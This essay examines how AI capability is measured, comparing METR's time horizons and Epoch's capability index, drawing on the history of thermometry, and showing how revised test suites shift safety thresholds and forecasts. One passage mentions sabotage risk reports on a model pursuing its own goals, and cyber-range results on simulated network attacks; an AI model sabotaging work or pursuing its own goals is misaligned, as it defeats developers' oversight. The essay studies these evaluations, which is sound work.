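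Even in software, the time a task takes a human may not always track how hard it is for a model. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model completed it. Price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes, and the METR researcher doesn't know why there was no correlation.

According to the note, a horizon of *X* hours also doesn't mean that an AI can take over all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR's suite can't measure such high reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% faulty. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over, either, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix.

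Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that these problems make the measure nearly worthless. METR lists several ways its tasks differ from real ones: programs can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, they rarely punish a single mistake, resources are seldom scarce, and the environment mostly doesn't change while the agent works. METR's researchers also rated the tasks for "messiness". In the original study, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The figure covers only models from early 2025 or before, so it is weak evidence about current ability. But it is still good evidence that the ordinary score leaves out something important, unless the messier tasks were also much longer.

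Witkin's other main complaint is about the people whose working times were used to set task lengths. On problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors METR hired for its baselines, so he concludes that horizons are inflated. Whether they are depends on whom the AI is meant to replace. A contractor who has never seen the software is a fair match for an AI that hasn't either, so a contractor's time is suitable for judging whether AI can replace a capable newcomer, but not whether it can replace the maintainer.

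The usual defence is that such errors change the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. Witkin replies that expertise may save more time on long tasks than on short ones. If experts needed half the contractors' time for one-hour tasks but an eighth for 16-hour tasks, a horizon that grew from 1 to 16 hours in contractor time would have grown from 30 minutes to 2 hours in expert time. That is two doublings instead of four, so growth over that period would be half as fast.

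The METR note answers that the suite's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so errors that vary with length should have little effect on the long-run trend. The numbers above support this, since losing two of about thirteen doublings would be a modest correction. But recent models all fall at the long end, where few tasks have measured times, and the note concedes that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Witkin's objection is therefore much stronger against the recent acceleration than against the trend since 2019. A reader replying to his essay sensibly argued that the graph contains some information, and that critics should predict where it will fail to generalize so that someone can check.

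If the danger is that AI will speed up AI research, the obvious outside criterion is how much faster researchers work with it. According to the METR note, estimating that speed-up from a time horizon would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand on tasks of each length, using records such as screen recordings. Without this information, the same time horizon could correspond to very different effects on research.

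Longer tasks alone won't solve this. The note raises the question of what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's suite had no tasks in which the model works with a human over several exchanges, so its scores can't distinguish the two.

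## Revising the measure and the concept together

To build a suite of year-long tasks, METR would have to decide what autonomy over a year means, yet most of the evidence about it would come from that suite. New measures often have this circular problem, because we need a theory of the quantity being measured to check the measure, and we need the measure to test the theory.

In *Inventing Temperature*, published in 2004, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists dealt with the circle before anyone had a reliable thermometer. Nobody can see temperature, so they inferred it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury:

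$$T = f(\text{height})$$

To find *f*, they had to compare heights with temperatures, but they couldn't determine the temperatures without *f*. AI evaluators face a similar problem when they infer ability from pass rates. They get their *f* from the curve assumed in item response theory (IRT).

### How thermometry got out of the circle

People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, had no numbers and showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. People trusted them because they mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope gives a single reading.

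To put numbers on a thermoscope, scientists needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter and the heat of the human body. A thermoscope without numbers can still show that a fixed point is bad, because its reading changes from one trial to the next. Even the temperature of boiling water varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. The steam above the water was steadier, and in 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using it.

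Fixing two points on a temperature scale doesn't determine the readings between them. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers can all be marked to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc tested which was right by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which he thought should give 50. The mercury thermometer came closest. But his method assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same heat at every temperature, which nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

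In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried to test thermometers with as few assumptions as possible. An object has only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type should agree across the whole range. Mercury thermometers failed this test because those made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. The test can rule out a type of thermometer, but it can't prove that the remaining type is right, since thermometers of one type may share an error.

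William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of ideal heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. Physicists had to correct the air thermometer to match his definition, but they had collected the data for the correction with ordinary thermometers. So they treated the old readings as nearly right, used them to calculate a correction, and repeated the calculation with the corrected readings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thermometer reads 200 and the correction is 1% of the true temperature. The first calculation gives 202, the second gives 202.02, and later ones barely change the result.

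Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, and may then use the better one to correct the original. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data resembles one round of this process. He started with human working time as the measure of difficulty, then used the models' scores to find where it is a poor measure. But the calculation above would converge just as well if the theory behind the 1% were wrong, so convergence shows only that the readings and the theory are consistent with each other.

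### What agreement between instruments shows

Chang concludes that we are justified in trusting a temperature scale because it fits with other instruments, theories and observations, and that no measurement rests on an unquestionable foundation. Philosophers call this view coherentism. One of his examples is the potter Josiah Wedgwood, who measured the heat of kilns too hot for mercury thermometers by how much pieces of clay shrank. Wedgwood's scale put the melting point of silver above 4,000°F. Scientists abandoned it after several methods based on other principles gave values of roughly 2,000°F, even though none of those methods was beyond doubt.

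A METR employee who ran a reading group there on Chang's book describes the same history differently. On this view, agreement between readings is evidence that one underlying cause produces them all, but it doesn't justify a measurement by itself. A cause that has simple relationships with many other things deserves the name "temperature". Some members of the group thought this was compatible with Chang's view, and the employee leaves the question open.

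The difference matters in practice because instruments can agree for reasons other than a common cause. Ten mercury thermometers made from the same glass will agree whether or not mercury expands evenly. Agreement is better evidence when the instruments work differently and cover a wide range. Even then, they may be measuring two properties that happen to rise together in every case examined, as hazardous skill and general ability might among current models.

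METR's two suites share most of their tasks, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that either is right. Two teams would come closer to Regnault's test if they separately built suites from the same written description of autonomy, ran the same models on both, and compared the gaps between models on each suite.

The METR employee also doubts that capability will be as well-behaved a quantity as temperature. If one model is better at programming in Python and another at translating Latin, which is more capable depends on the tasks we care about. It is also unclear whether we should measure the neural network alone or together with its software and tools. And we can't tell what a system can do from a figure for its capability unless we also have one for the difficulty of tasks, a requirement with no close parallel in thermometry. The Latin example seems the most serious problem, because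 better instruments would only confirm that there are two abilities.

One pair of AI measures agrees fairly well. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so researchers there and at Google DeepMind, which funded the work, looked for a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits the two-parameter item response theory (IRT) model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item. Epoch calls a benchmark's discrimination its slope, and it publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

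The researchers then compared capability with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both figures and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This suggests a common cause, but that cause might be skill at self-contained problems with answers that a program can check, since both measures rely heavily on them. On the fitted line, an increase of 0.19 in capability doubles the horizon from any starting level, so steady growth on Epoch's scale is exponential growth on METR's.

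### Order and equal intervals

Which of these pictures of progress is right depends on what the numbers represent. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a theory in which measuring means assigning numbers that preserve relationships between things. For example, if one AI system is at least as capable as another, its number should be at least as high. Numbers that preserve only this relationship form an ordinal scale, like a thermoscope's. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in what is being measured, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 50°C to 60°C. We need an interval scale to say that progress has sped up, because we are comparing the size of one improvement with another.

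Item response theory (IRT) seems to provide an interval scale, but the intervals come from its link function, the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a pass rate. The usual link is the logistic curve, and a simpler alternative is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Suppose a developer releases three models six months apart, and they pass 50%, 80% and 98% of a benchmark.

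| | First model | Second model | Third model | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50% | 80% | 98% | 0.6 |
| Ability, logistic link | 0 | 1.39 | 3.89 | 1.8 |
| Ability, straight-line link | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.6 |

Progress nearly doubled in speed with the logistic link but slowed by 40% with the straight line. Both links fitted Ho and colleagues' real data about equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

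Using many benchmarks reduces this problem. The third model is near the ceiling of this benchmark but would be in the middle of a harder one, where the two links are much more alike. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good vertical axis, but accepts that the choice of link makes little difference to the broad shape of Epoch's chart. Epoch's scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the chart would look similar if it plotted ranks instead.

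His main objection is that the remedy works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, the data determine nothing beyond the order. Take any function *g* that always rises, replace each ability θ with *g*(θ), and redraw each item's curve to match:

$$\theta^* = g(\theta), \qquad P_j^*(\theta^*) = P_j(g^{-1}(\theta^*)) = P_j(\theta)$$

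Both versions predict the same pass rates, so no set of marks can be evidence for one over the other. Mokken scaling, a psychometric method, assumes only that the chance of passing never falls as ability rises, so it can order abilities but not measure the distances between them.

The Rasch model shows how much freedom this leaves. With *u* = e^θ and *v* = e^b, it can be written in two ways:

$$\sigma(\theta - b) = \frac{u}{u + v}$$

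If θ rises by 1 every year, progress is steady on the left-hand scale, but on the right-hand scale *u* is multiplied by about 2.7 every year, so progress appears to accelerate. METR's equation has the same two forms when its slope β is 1, with the horizon in hours corresponding to *u* and its logarithm to θ.

One advantage of the Rasch model's usual scale is that an extra unit of ability raises the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every item. This isn't true when items differ in discrimination, as they do in Epoch's index, where the same improvement raises the log-odds more on some benchmarks than on others. Even in the Rasch model, as Lewis points out, the unit describes the odds of answering questions correctly. Equal units may not correspond to equal amounts of the skill that the questions are supposed to test.

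Psychologists have argued for decades about whether traits such as intelligence come in measurable amounts. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, objected that his field assumes they do when it should test this first. One person can be more intelligent than another even if there is no fact about whether two differences in intelligence are equal. An IRT model that fits the marks well doesn't settle the question, because the model is built on the assumption that the trait comes in measurable amounts.

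Michell also noticed that IRT gets its intervals from the unpredictability of answers near each item's threshold, so making the items more precise would eventually destroy the interval scale. If a test had ten items with sharp thresholds, everyone above an item's threshold would pass it and everyone below would fail. We could then tell that someone who passed nine items was more able than someone who passed seven, but not how far apart the thresholds were. Lewis replies that sharp items may not be better, because a pass rate of 70% carries more information than a bare pass. This is fair if the unpredictability comes from the ability itself, but not if it comes from faulty items or luck.

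### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Lewis thinks that the straight line on Epoch's chart and the exponential curve on METR's show essentially the same thing on different vertical axes. He doubts that hours are the right axis. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two models would be larger than all earlier AI progress. On a logarithmic axis, it is about 1.3 doublings. The comparison is slightly unfair because the 719-minute figure is very uncertain, but any quantity that more than doubles between releases will give the same result.

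Epoch's and METR's measures also both show progress speeding up in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to four, which makes progress 1.75 times as fast. Lewis suggests that both accelerations could come from joining tests that differ in discrimination.

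Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of how much benchmarks can differ in discrimination, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty. Yet a model that improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. An analyst who assumed the two were equally discriminating would infer a much larger improvement from the ARC-AGI scores than from the WeirdML scores.

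METR's suite could produce a similar effect because it combines one-step tasks with much longer ones. An agent has to get many steps right to finish a long task, so a small improvement on each step can greatly raise its chance of success. This would give long tasks higher discrimination. In METR's data, progress speeds up when models pass about 25% of the suite, roughly where the one-step tasks end. METR's equation has a slope for each model but not for each task, so it cannot directly correct for this.

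The explanation is weaker for Epoch's index, because its equation does estimate a slope for each benchmark. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, but he accepts that the equation may have adjusted for this correctly. Old benchmarks may also look less discriminating only because most of the tested models score close to the maximum on them. His argument therefore also depends on a change in what the benchmarks test. Many of the newer ones cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared late in 2024. If the index came to give these skills more weight, it would have exaggerated the models' general progress.

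We can partly test this with a single benchmark, because its items and their discrimination stay the same. Low discrimination would shrink the gains before and after 2024 equally, so a real acceleration should still be visible. Epoch looked for one on WeirdML and found none, which supports Lewis. It found one on a group of mathematics benchmarks, but all but one of those date from 2024 or later, so the group has the same weakness as the full index. One benchmark is limited evidence, and WeirdML may test something that reasoning models are worse at.

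The evidence for an acceleration was already not conclusive. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations. Benchmarks in the simulated data also became harder at a steady rate, so the simulations don't show how the method performs when many new benchmarks appear at once.

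The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence that progress sped up than it seems. If new kinds of test entered both measures at about the same level of ability, both would bend at about the same time even if progress had been steady. It is still quite possible that progress sped up, because reasoning models were a real technical advance. A better test would be to run models from 2023 to 2025 on a fixed set of tasks with similar discrimination and see whether the bend remains.

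### Epoch's case for its index

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes its capability index as linear, so a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" whether it starts at 100 or 140. Individual scores mean nothing in isolation, but a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the score. When the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

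Some evidence supports this. The index uses no information about release dates or computing power, yet the capability of leading models rises in a fairly straight line. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains 81% of the variation on average. When the researchers repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but it doesn't address Lewis's objection, because random subsets contain the same mixture of older and newer tests.

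We can at least check the criterion "impressive" against people's reactions, and in one comparison the scores don't match them. In an analysis that included models from before 2023, GPT-3 had a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 had 1.62 and GPT-5 had 2.61. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.6 times the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had grown used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the early estimates are unreliable because they rest on little data. Lewis thinks the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match anyone's impressions.

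Lewis still believes the numbers are more than ordinal, because people can often compare differences roughly without a scale. Most would agree, for example, that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. By the same kind of judgement, capability is probably closer to linear in Epoch's index than in the index raised to the 250th power. This seems right, so the index can support rough claims about large differences. A claim that progress nearly doubled in speed is harder to support, because a moderate bend in the scale could create or remove the apparent speedup.

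Lewis is more pessimistic about measuring AI than about measuring temperature. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differed by a few degrees, and scientists could calibrate them using ice and steam. Some measures of AI show linear progress while others show exponential progress, and there are no equivalent reference points for calibrating them. He recommends asking narrower questions where possible. For cyber risk, these would include how many attacks occur and what insurers charge. Such evidence is easier to interpret, but it tends to arrive after the damage, so it can't replace the tests developers run before releasing a model.

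### New labels and new quantities

The first version of Epoch's scale put GPT-5 at about 2.7, and the current index puts it at 150. The number changed because Epoch rescaled its results, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the original paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting had 2.65, so one old unit equals about 24 points. Like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, this conversion keeps the relative sizes of differences the same. The step from GPT-4 to o1 is 1.8 times the step from o1 to GPT-5 on both scales.

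Other changes to the index go beyond relabeling. The original paper used least squares with a penalty on extreme values. Epoch now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible scores for each model. The two reference models have fixed scores and therefore no uncertainty, so the other models' ranges describe their position relative to these two. Epoch also refits the index when new results arrive, which can shift old scores slightly.

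When a benchmark is repaired, scores from the old version also need adjusting. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had an error rate of 40%, so Epoch treats 60% as the maximum score on that version and converts an old score of 30% to 50%. If a model has results on both versions, Epoch uses only the result from the corrected one. The rescaling assumes that models never got credit on a faulty problem, which is reasonable when answers are hard to guess. Epoch's aim is to estimate the same ability more accurately.

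METR's larger suite is harder to classify. The unit is still minutes of human work, and METR describes version 1.1 on its results page as the same methodology with more tasks. But the meaning of a two-hour horizon depends on which two-hour tasks are in the suite, so adding tasks can change the quantity being measured. Readers can miss that change when the unit stays the same, whereas a new scale would make it obvious. According to METR's note on the measure's limits, nobody has precisely defined what population of tasks the suite represents, so reasonable ways of extending it to months or years could give quite different trends.

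Among the seven models with horizons on both versions, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank while GPT-5's lead over the GPT-4 models grew. Relabeling the logarithmic scale would have stretched or shrunk all the gaps by the same factor, though random error might explain some of the difference. The revision didn't change the order of the seven models, but it did change the intervals between them, and any estimate of the speed of progress depends on those intervals.

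### When a benchmark defines the capability

AI benchmarks may be changing what people mean by capability, much as thermometers changed what people meant by temperature. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that this change makes weak benchmarks look valid. Researchers treat success on a benchmark as evidence of a capability, developers build systems that succeed on it, and eventually the field understands the capability as whatever the benchmark detects.

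This differs from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Under Goodhart's law the target stays the same, so if models became better at METR's tasks without becoming more autonomous, we could still recognize the failure. The process that worries Kalaitzidis would change the meaning of "autonomous" to "good at long, self-contained software tasks", so the same result would no longer seem like a failure.

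He proposes that evaluators state the capability they claim to test, identify the theories behind the claim, work out what a system would need under those theories, and ask whether a system lacking that could still pass. He applies this to a proposal for AI that learns autonomously from the world. The proposal draws on several traditions of research on learning, including cybernetics, in which learning requires continuous feedback between a system and its surroundings. One of the proposed measures is how quickly a system reaches a set level of performance, but a system without such feedback might do equally well.

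This standard is partly too strict for dangerous capabilities. A model that breaks into a network by imitating thousands of earlier attacks does as much damage as one that understands what it is doing. How the model succeeds matters when evaluators need to predict its behaviour outside the test, such as whether it could break into a network unlike any it has seen.

Changing the concept can also be right. Scientists were right to trust thermometers over touch, because the new concept of temperature explained far more than the old one. But unlike the things a thermometer measures, AI models are trained by developers to score well, so agreement between benchmarks may partly reflect what developers have chosen to work on.

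Ho and colleagues looked for one form of this effect by comparing models' estimated capability on two groups of benchmarks: those for which a leading developer had published results and those that no leading developer had reported. The models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about developers tuning their models to particular benchmarks. It can't rule out the problem Kalaitzidis describes, because both groups consist mostly of well-defined tasks with set scoring rules. If the whole field has come to equate capability with such tasks, models would score similarly on both groups for that reason.

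Kalaitzidis says evaluators could prove him wrong by showing that ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his procedure. He argues from a single worked audit and offers no such comparison, so the size of the problem remains unknown.

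## What a revised score does to safety thresholds and forecasts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Nobody can test for that directly, so evaluators choose a suite of tests as a proxy and set a cut-off score that they expect a model to reach before it becomes that dangerous. Someone at the company then makes a judgement based on the result and other evidence.

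An argument can fail even when each step has good evidence, because the conclusion of one study may not be the starting point of the next (Reynolds, 2026, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*). Suppose one study shows that a model working alone passes 60% of a cyber suite, and another shows that hackers break into more networks when they use a chat product built on that model. Both can be right, but they concern different systems, so together they don't show that a score of 60% means danger. Reynolds recommends checking that the object, population, conditions, outcome and period match wherever an argument moves from one study to the next. Revising a suite can create a mismatch where there was none, because the evidence for the safety threshold came from the old suite.

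### Why a cut-off can't keep its number

Suppose a company promises extra security once a model can take over an ordinary office network without help. Experts find that no model scoring below 60% on the company's cyber suite can do this, so the company sets the cut-off at 60%. It then switches to a harder suite that lowers every model's log-odds of passing by 1.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Old suite, cut-off 60% | New suite, cut-off 60% | New suite, cut-off 36% |
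|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 27% | below | below | below |
| Q | 70% | 46% | above | below | above |
| R | 85% | 68% | above | above | above |

If the company keeps the 60% cut-off, model Q no longer needs the extra security, although it is as capable as before. To reach that cut-off on the new suite, a model would have to be good enough to score 80% on the old one. The new-suite equivalent of the old cut-off is 36%, which the company can find only by linking the two versions. That link will be uncertain. If the true shift could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, the equivalent cut-off lies between 29% and 43%, and a cautious company would use 29%.

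Leaving a cut-off unchanged when a test suite is revised can also make a model look more dangerous. GPT-5 scored 138 minutes on the first version of METR's suite and 214 minutes on version 1.1, so it would have exceeded a three-hour cut-off only on version 1.1.

The wording of a safety threshold should stay the same when a score is revised. The wording describes the harm the company wants to prevent, while the score is meaningful only because evidence connects it to that wording. If the company changes both at once, outsiders can't tell whether a model fell below the threshold because the test improved or because the company weakened its commitment.

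### What the companies' frameworks require

Anthropic defines its policy's thresholds in words and doesn't fix the evaluations in advance. In 2024 it dropped the idea of having its Board approve tests beforehand, because its best tests changed too often and predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative. According to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026), the company had already replaced the autonomy tasks named in the original policy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was necessary. Anthropic thought the new tasks better tested the wording, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours".

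Under the July 2026 version, the Board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, but it does not have to approve a change of test. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that gives its evaluations and their results and discusses whether the company believes its models have crossed any thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. It must also review changes to precautions, deployment decisions and safety goals since the last report, but this list does not include changes to tests. Anthropic could therefore replace a test suite without publishing a comparison of old and new scores.

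Anthropic has also changed the wording of its thresholds several times in 2026. In April it clarified that its threshold for automated AI research refers to doubling the rate of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools but holds steady with them, the tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't crossed.

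Anthropic's reason is that progress in such a case would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is reasonable, but METR's estimate put Anthropic close to this threshold, so a clarification like this could decide whether the company has crossed it. The unit used to measure progress also matters. Anthropic uses inputs to illustrate a doubling. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency together grow 9-fold in a normal year, they would grow 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. Someone who judged progress by test scores instead would first have to choose a scale, and could reach a different answer.

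Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates wording from cut-offs more clearly. It describes "critical capability levels" in words and adds "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert assessments. An alert is supposed to come early enough that a model won't reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may adjust the alert thresholds if progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too small. It may also update a threshold after a model reaches it, if assessors judge that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the assessors have good evidence, but it means the company can respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. Publishing the old and new thresholds would let others judge whether the change was justified.

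OpenAI has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI may well learn from such models how to improve the thresholds, but this is also when it has the most to gain from weakening them.

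### When a test can no longer rule a capability out

Evaluators can use a suite to rule out a danger if its tasks are easier than the dangerous act. For example, a model that can't exploit a single simple flaw can't take over a network. But if a model saturates the suite by passing every task, evaluators can't tell from its score whether it could take over a network.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the system cards for Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, warned that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

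Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its assessments, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6. The new trigger is easier to maintain when an evaluation suite changes, because evaluators only have to know which of two models is more capable, not how close either is to being dangerous. But a written risk report depends heavily on its writers' judgement.

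OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty with its model Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability based on its evaluations and expert assessments. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work as a result, and later that many Astra and cyber-related research projects were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. A saturated test leads to more caution if a company acts when it can't rule out a danger, but to less if the company waits for proof that the danger is present.

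### Forecasts that move with the suite

Forecasters often extend the trend in time horizons to a target. If the current horizon is *H*, the target is *T* and the doubling time is *d*, the time left is

$$t = d \log_2(T/H)$$

In April 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures moved its forecast dates earlier and cited the switch to version 1.1 of METR's suite as one reason. The formula shows how such a switch can bring a date forward. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and uses METR's doubling times since 2023 and a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

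| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1, same target | Version 1.1, converted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time | 165 days | 131 days | 131 days |
| Target | 167 hours | 167 hours | 634 hours |
| Time to target | 28 months | 21 months | 30 months |

The switch brings the date forward by about six months, mostly because the doubling time is shorter. The last column also converts the target, using the line fitted earlier to link the two versions, which makes the date slightly later than on the old version. That conversion extrapolates far beyond the data, so the resulting 634 hours is only an illustration.

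Whether to convert the target depends on what it stands for. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will complete month-long projects should keep it at 167 hours and use whichever version estimates horizons better. But if the forecaster chose 167 hours because of what a model with that score on the old suite would be able to do, the target has to be converted to the new scale. The six months is not an estimate of how much the switch contributed to AI Futures' earlier dates, because AI Futures gave other reasons for them and its forecast may not follow this formula.

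A revision that changes the level of scores but not their growth rate has less effect on forecasts. METR's March correction, which cut scores by up to 20%, delays a forecast by at most about six weeks if scores double every 131 days. But a 20% cut can move a model from above a fixed threshold to below it.

Revisions by METR affect many forecasts at once because much of the public evidence comes from its suite. In his audit of forecasting evidence, Costa found that version 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73%. The audit covers a selected sample of AI systems, so the share in the whole field may differ. He concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system. Forecasters who cite several trends should therefore check whether those trends all come from the same suite.

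### The UK estimate for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons for cyberattack tasks at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it put their doubling time at 8 months, and in February 2026 at 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this as an acceleration but doesn't say how much of the change came from new models and how much from changes in method.

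The choice of success rate can't explain the shorter doubling time in February, because the November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%. The February figure also doesn't depend on one exceptional model, since leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Introducing this limit between the two estimates would probably have lengthened the doubling time, because recent models benefit most from extra tokens.

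The starting date of the fit is a more likely explanation. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but AISI doesn't state in its post when the November fit began. On the first version of METR's suite, starting in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened the doubling time by 34%, with the same tasks. AISI's estimate fell by 41%. If the November fit included earlier years, the later start could explain much of the drop, although several strong new models could also have contributed. AISI could settle this by repeating the November fit with a late-2024 start and publishing the result.

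The recent rate has some independent support. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over roughly the same period. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either AISI trend predicted. But only six tasks in AISI's suite take eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time, and the sixth every time AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate horizons.

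AISI therefore also tests models on simulated attacks on small company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These results are more direct evidence about real attacks than a time horizon is, though the networks are undefended and the attacker starts with access. However, two ranges are too few to fit a trend, so they are less useful for forecasting the danger.

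### Whether lower estimates need stronger evidence

Missing a danger can cost far more than taking an unnecessary precaution. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, a company that wants the lowest expected cost should act when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should take precautions at any probability above 5%. A revision that lowers the probability from 8% to 3% would end those precautions, and if the revision is wrong, the harm may be irreversible. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for revisions that lower an estimate. Developers also have an interest in avoiding expensive precautions, which could influence their choice of method.

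The main argument against a stricter standard for lowering an estimate is that it biases the estimate. Suppose evaluators propose ten revisions, all mistaken, of which five multiply the estimate by 1.25 and five by 0.8. If they accept all ten, the errors cancel. If the stricter standard blocks three of the reductions, the estimate ends up almost twice as high as it should be. People who learn that the figures only go up will stop trusting them, and a company may spend its safety budget on the wrong danger. The formula already accounts for the greater harm from a miss, so an evaluator who also inflates the probability counts the same concern twice.

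Developers may also benefit from a revision in either direction. A company that wants a low danger rating may also want a long time horizon to impress customers and investors, and both can be based on the same evaluation runs. It would be better to require independent checks whenever the people making a revision benefit from it, whether the score rises or falls.

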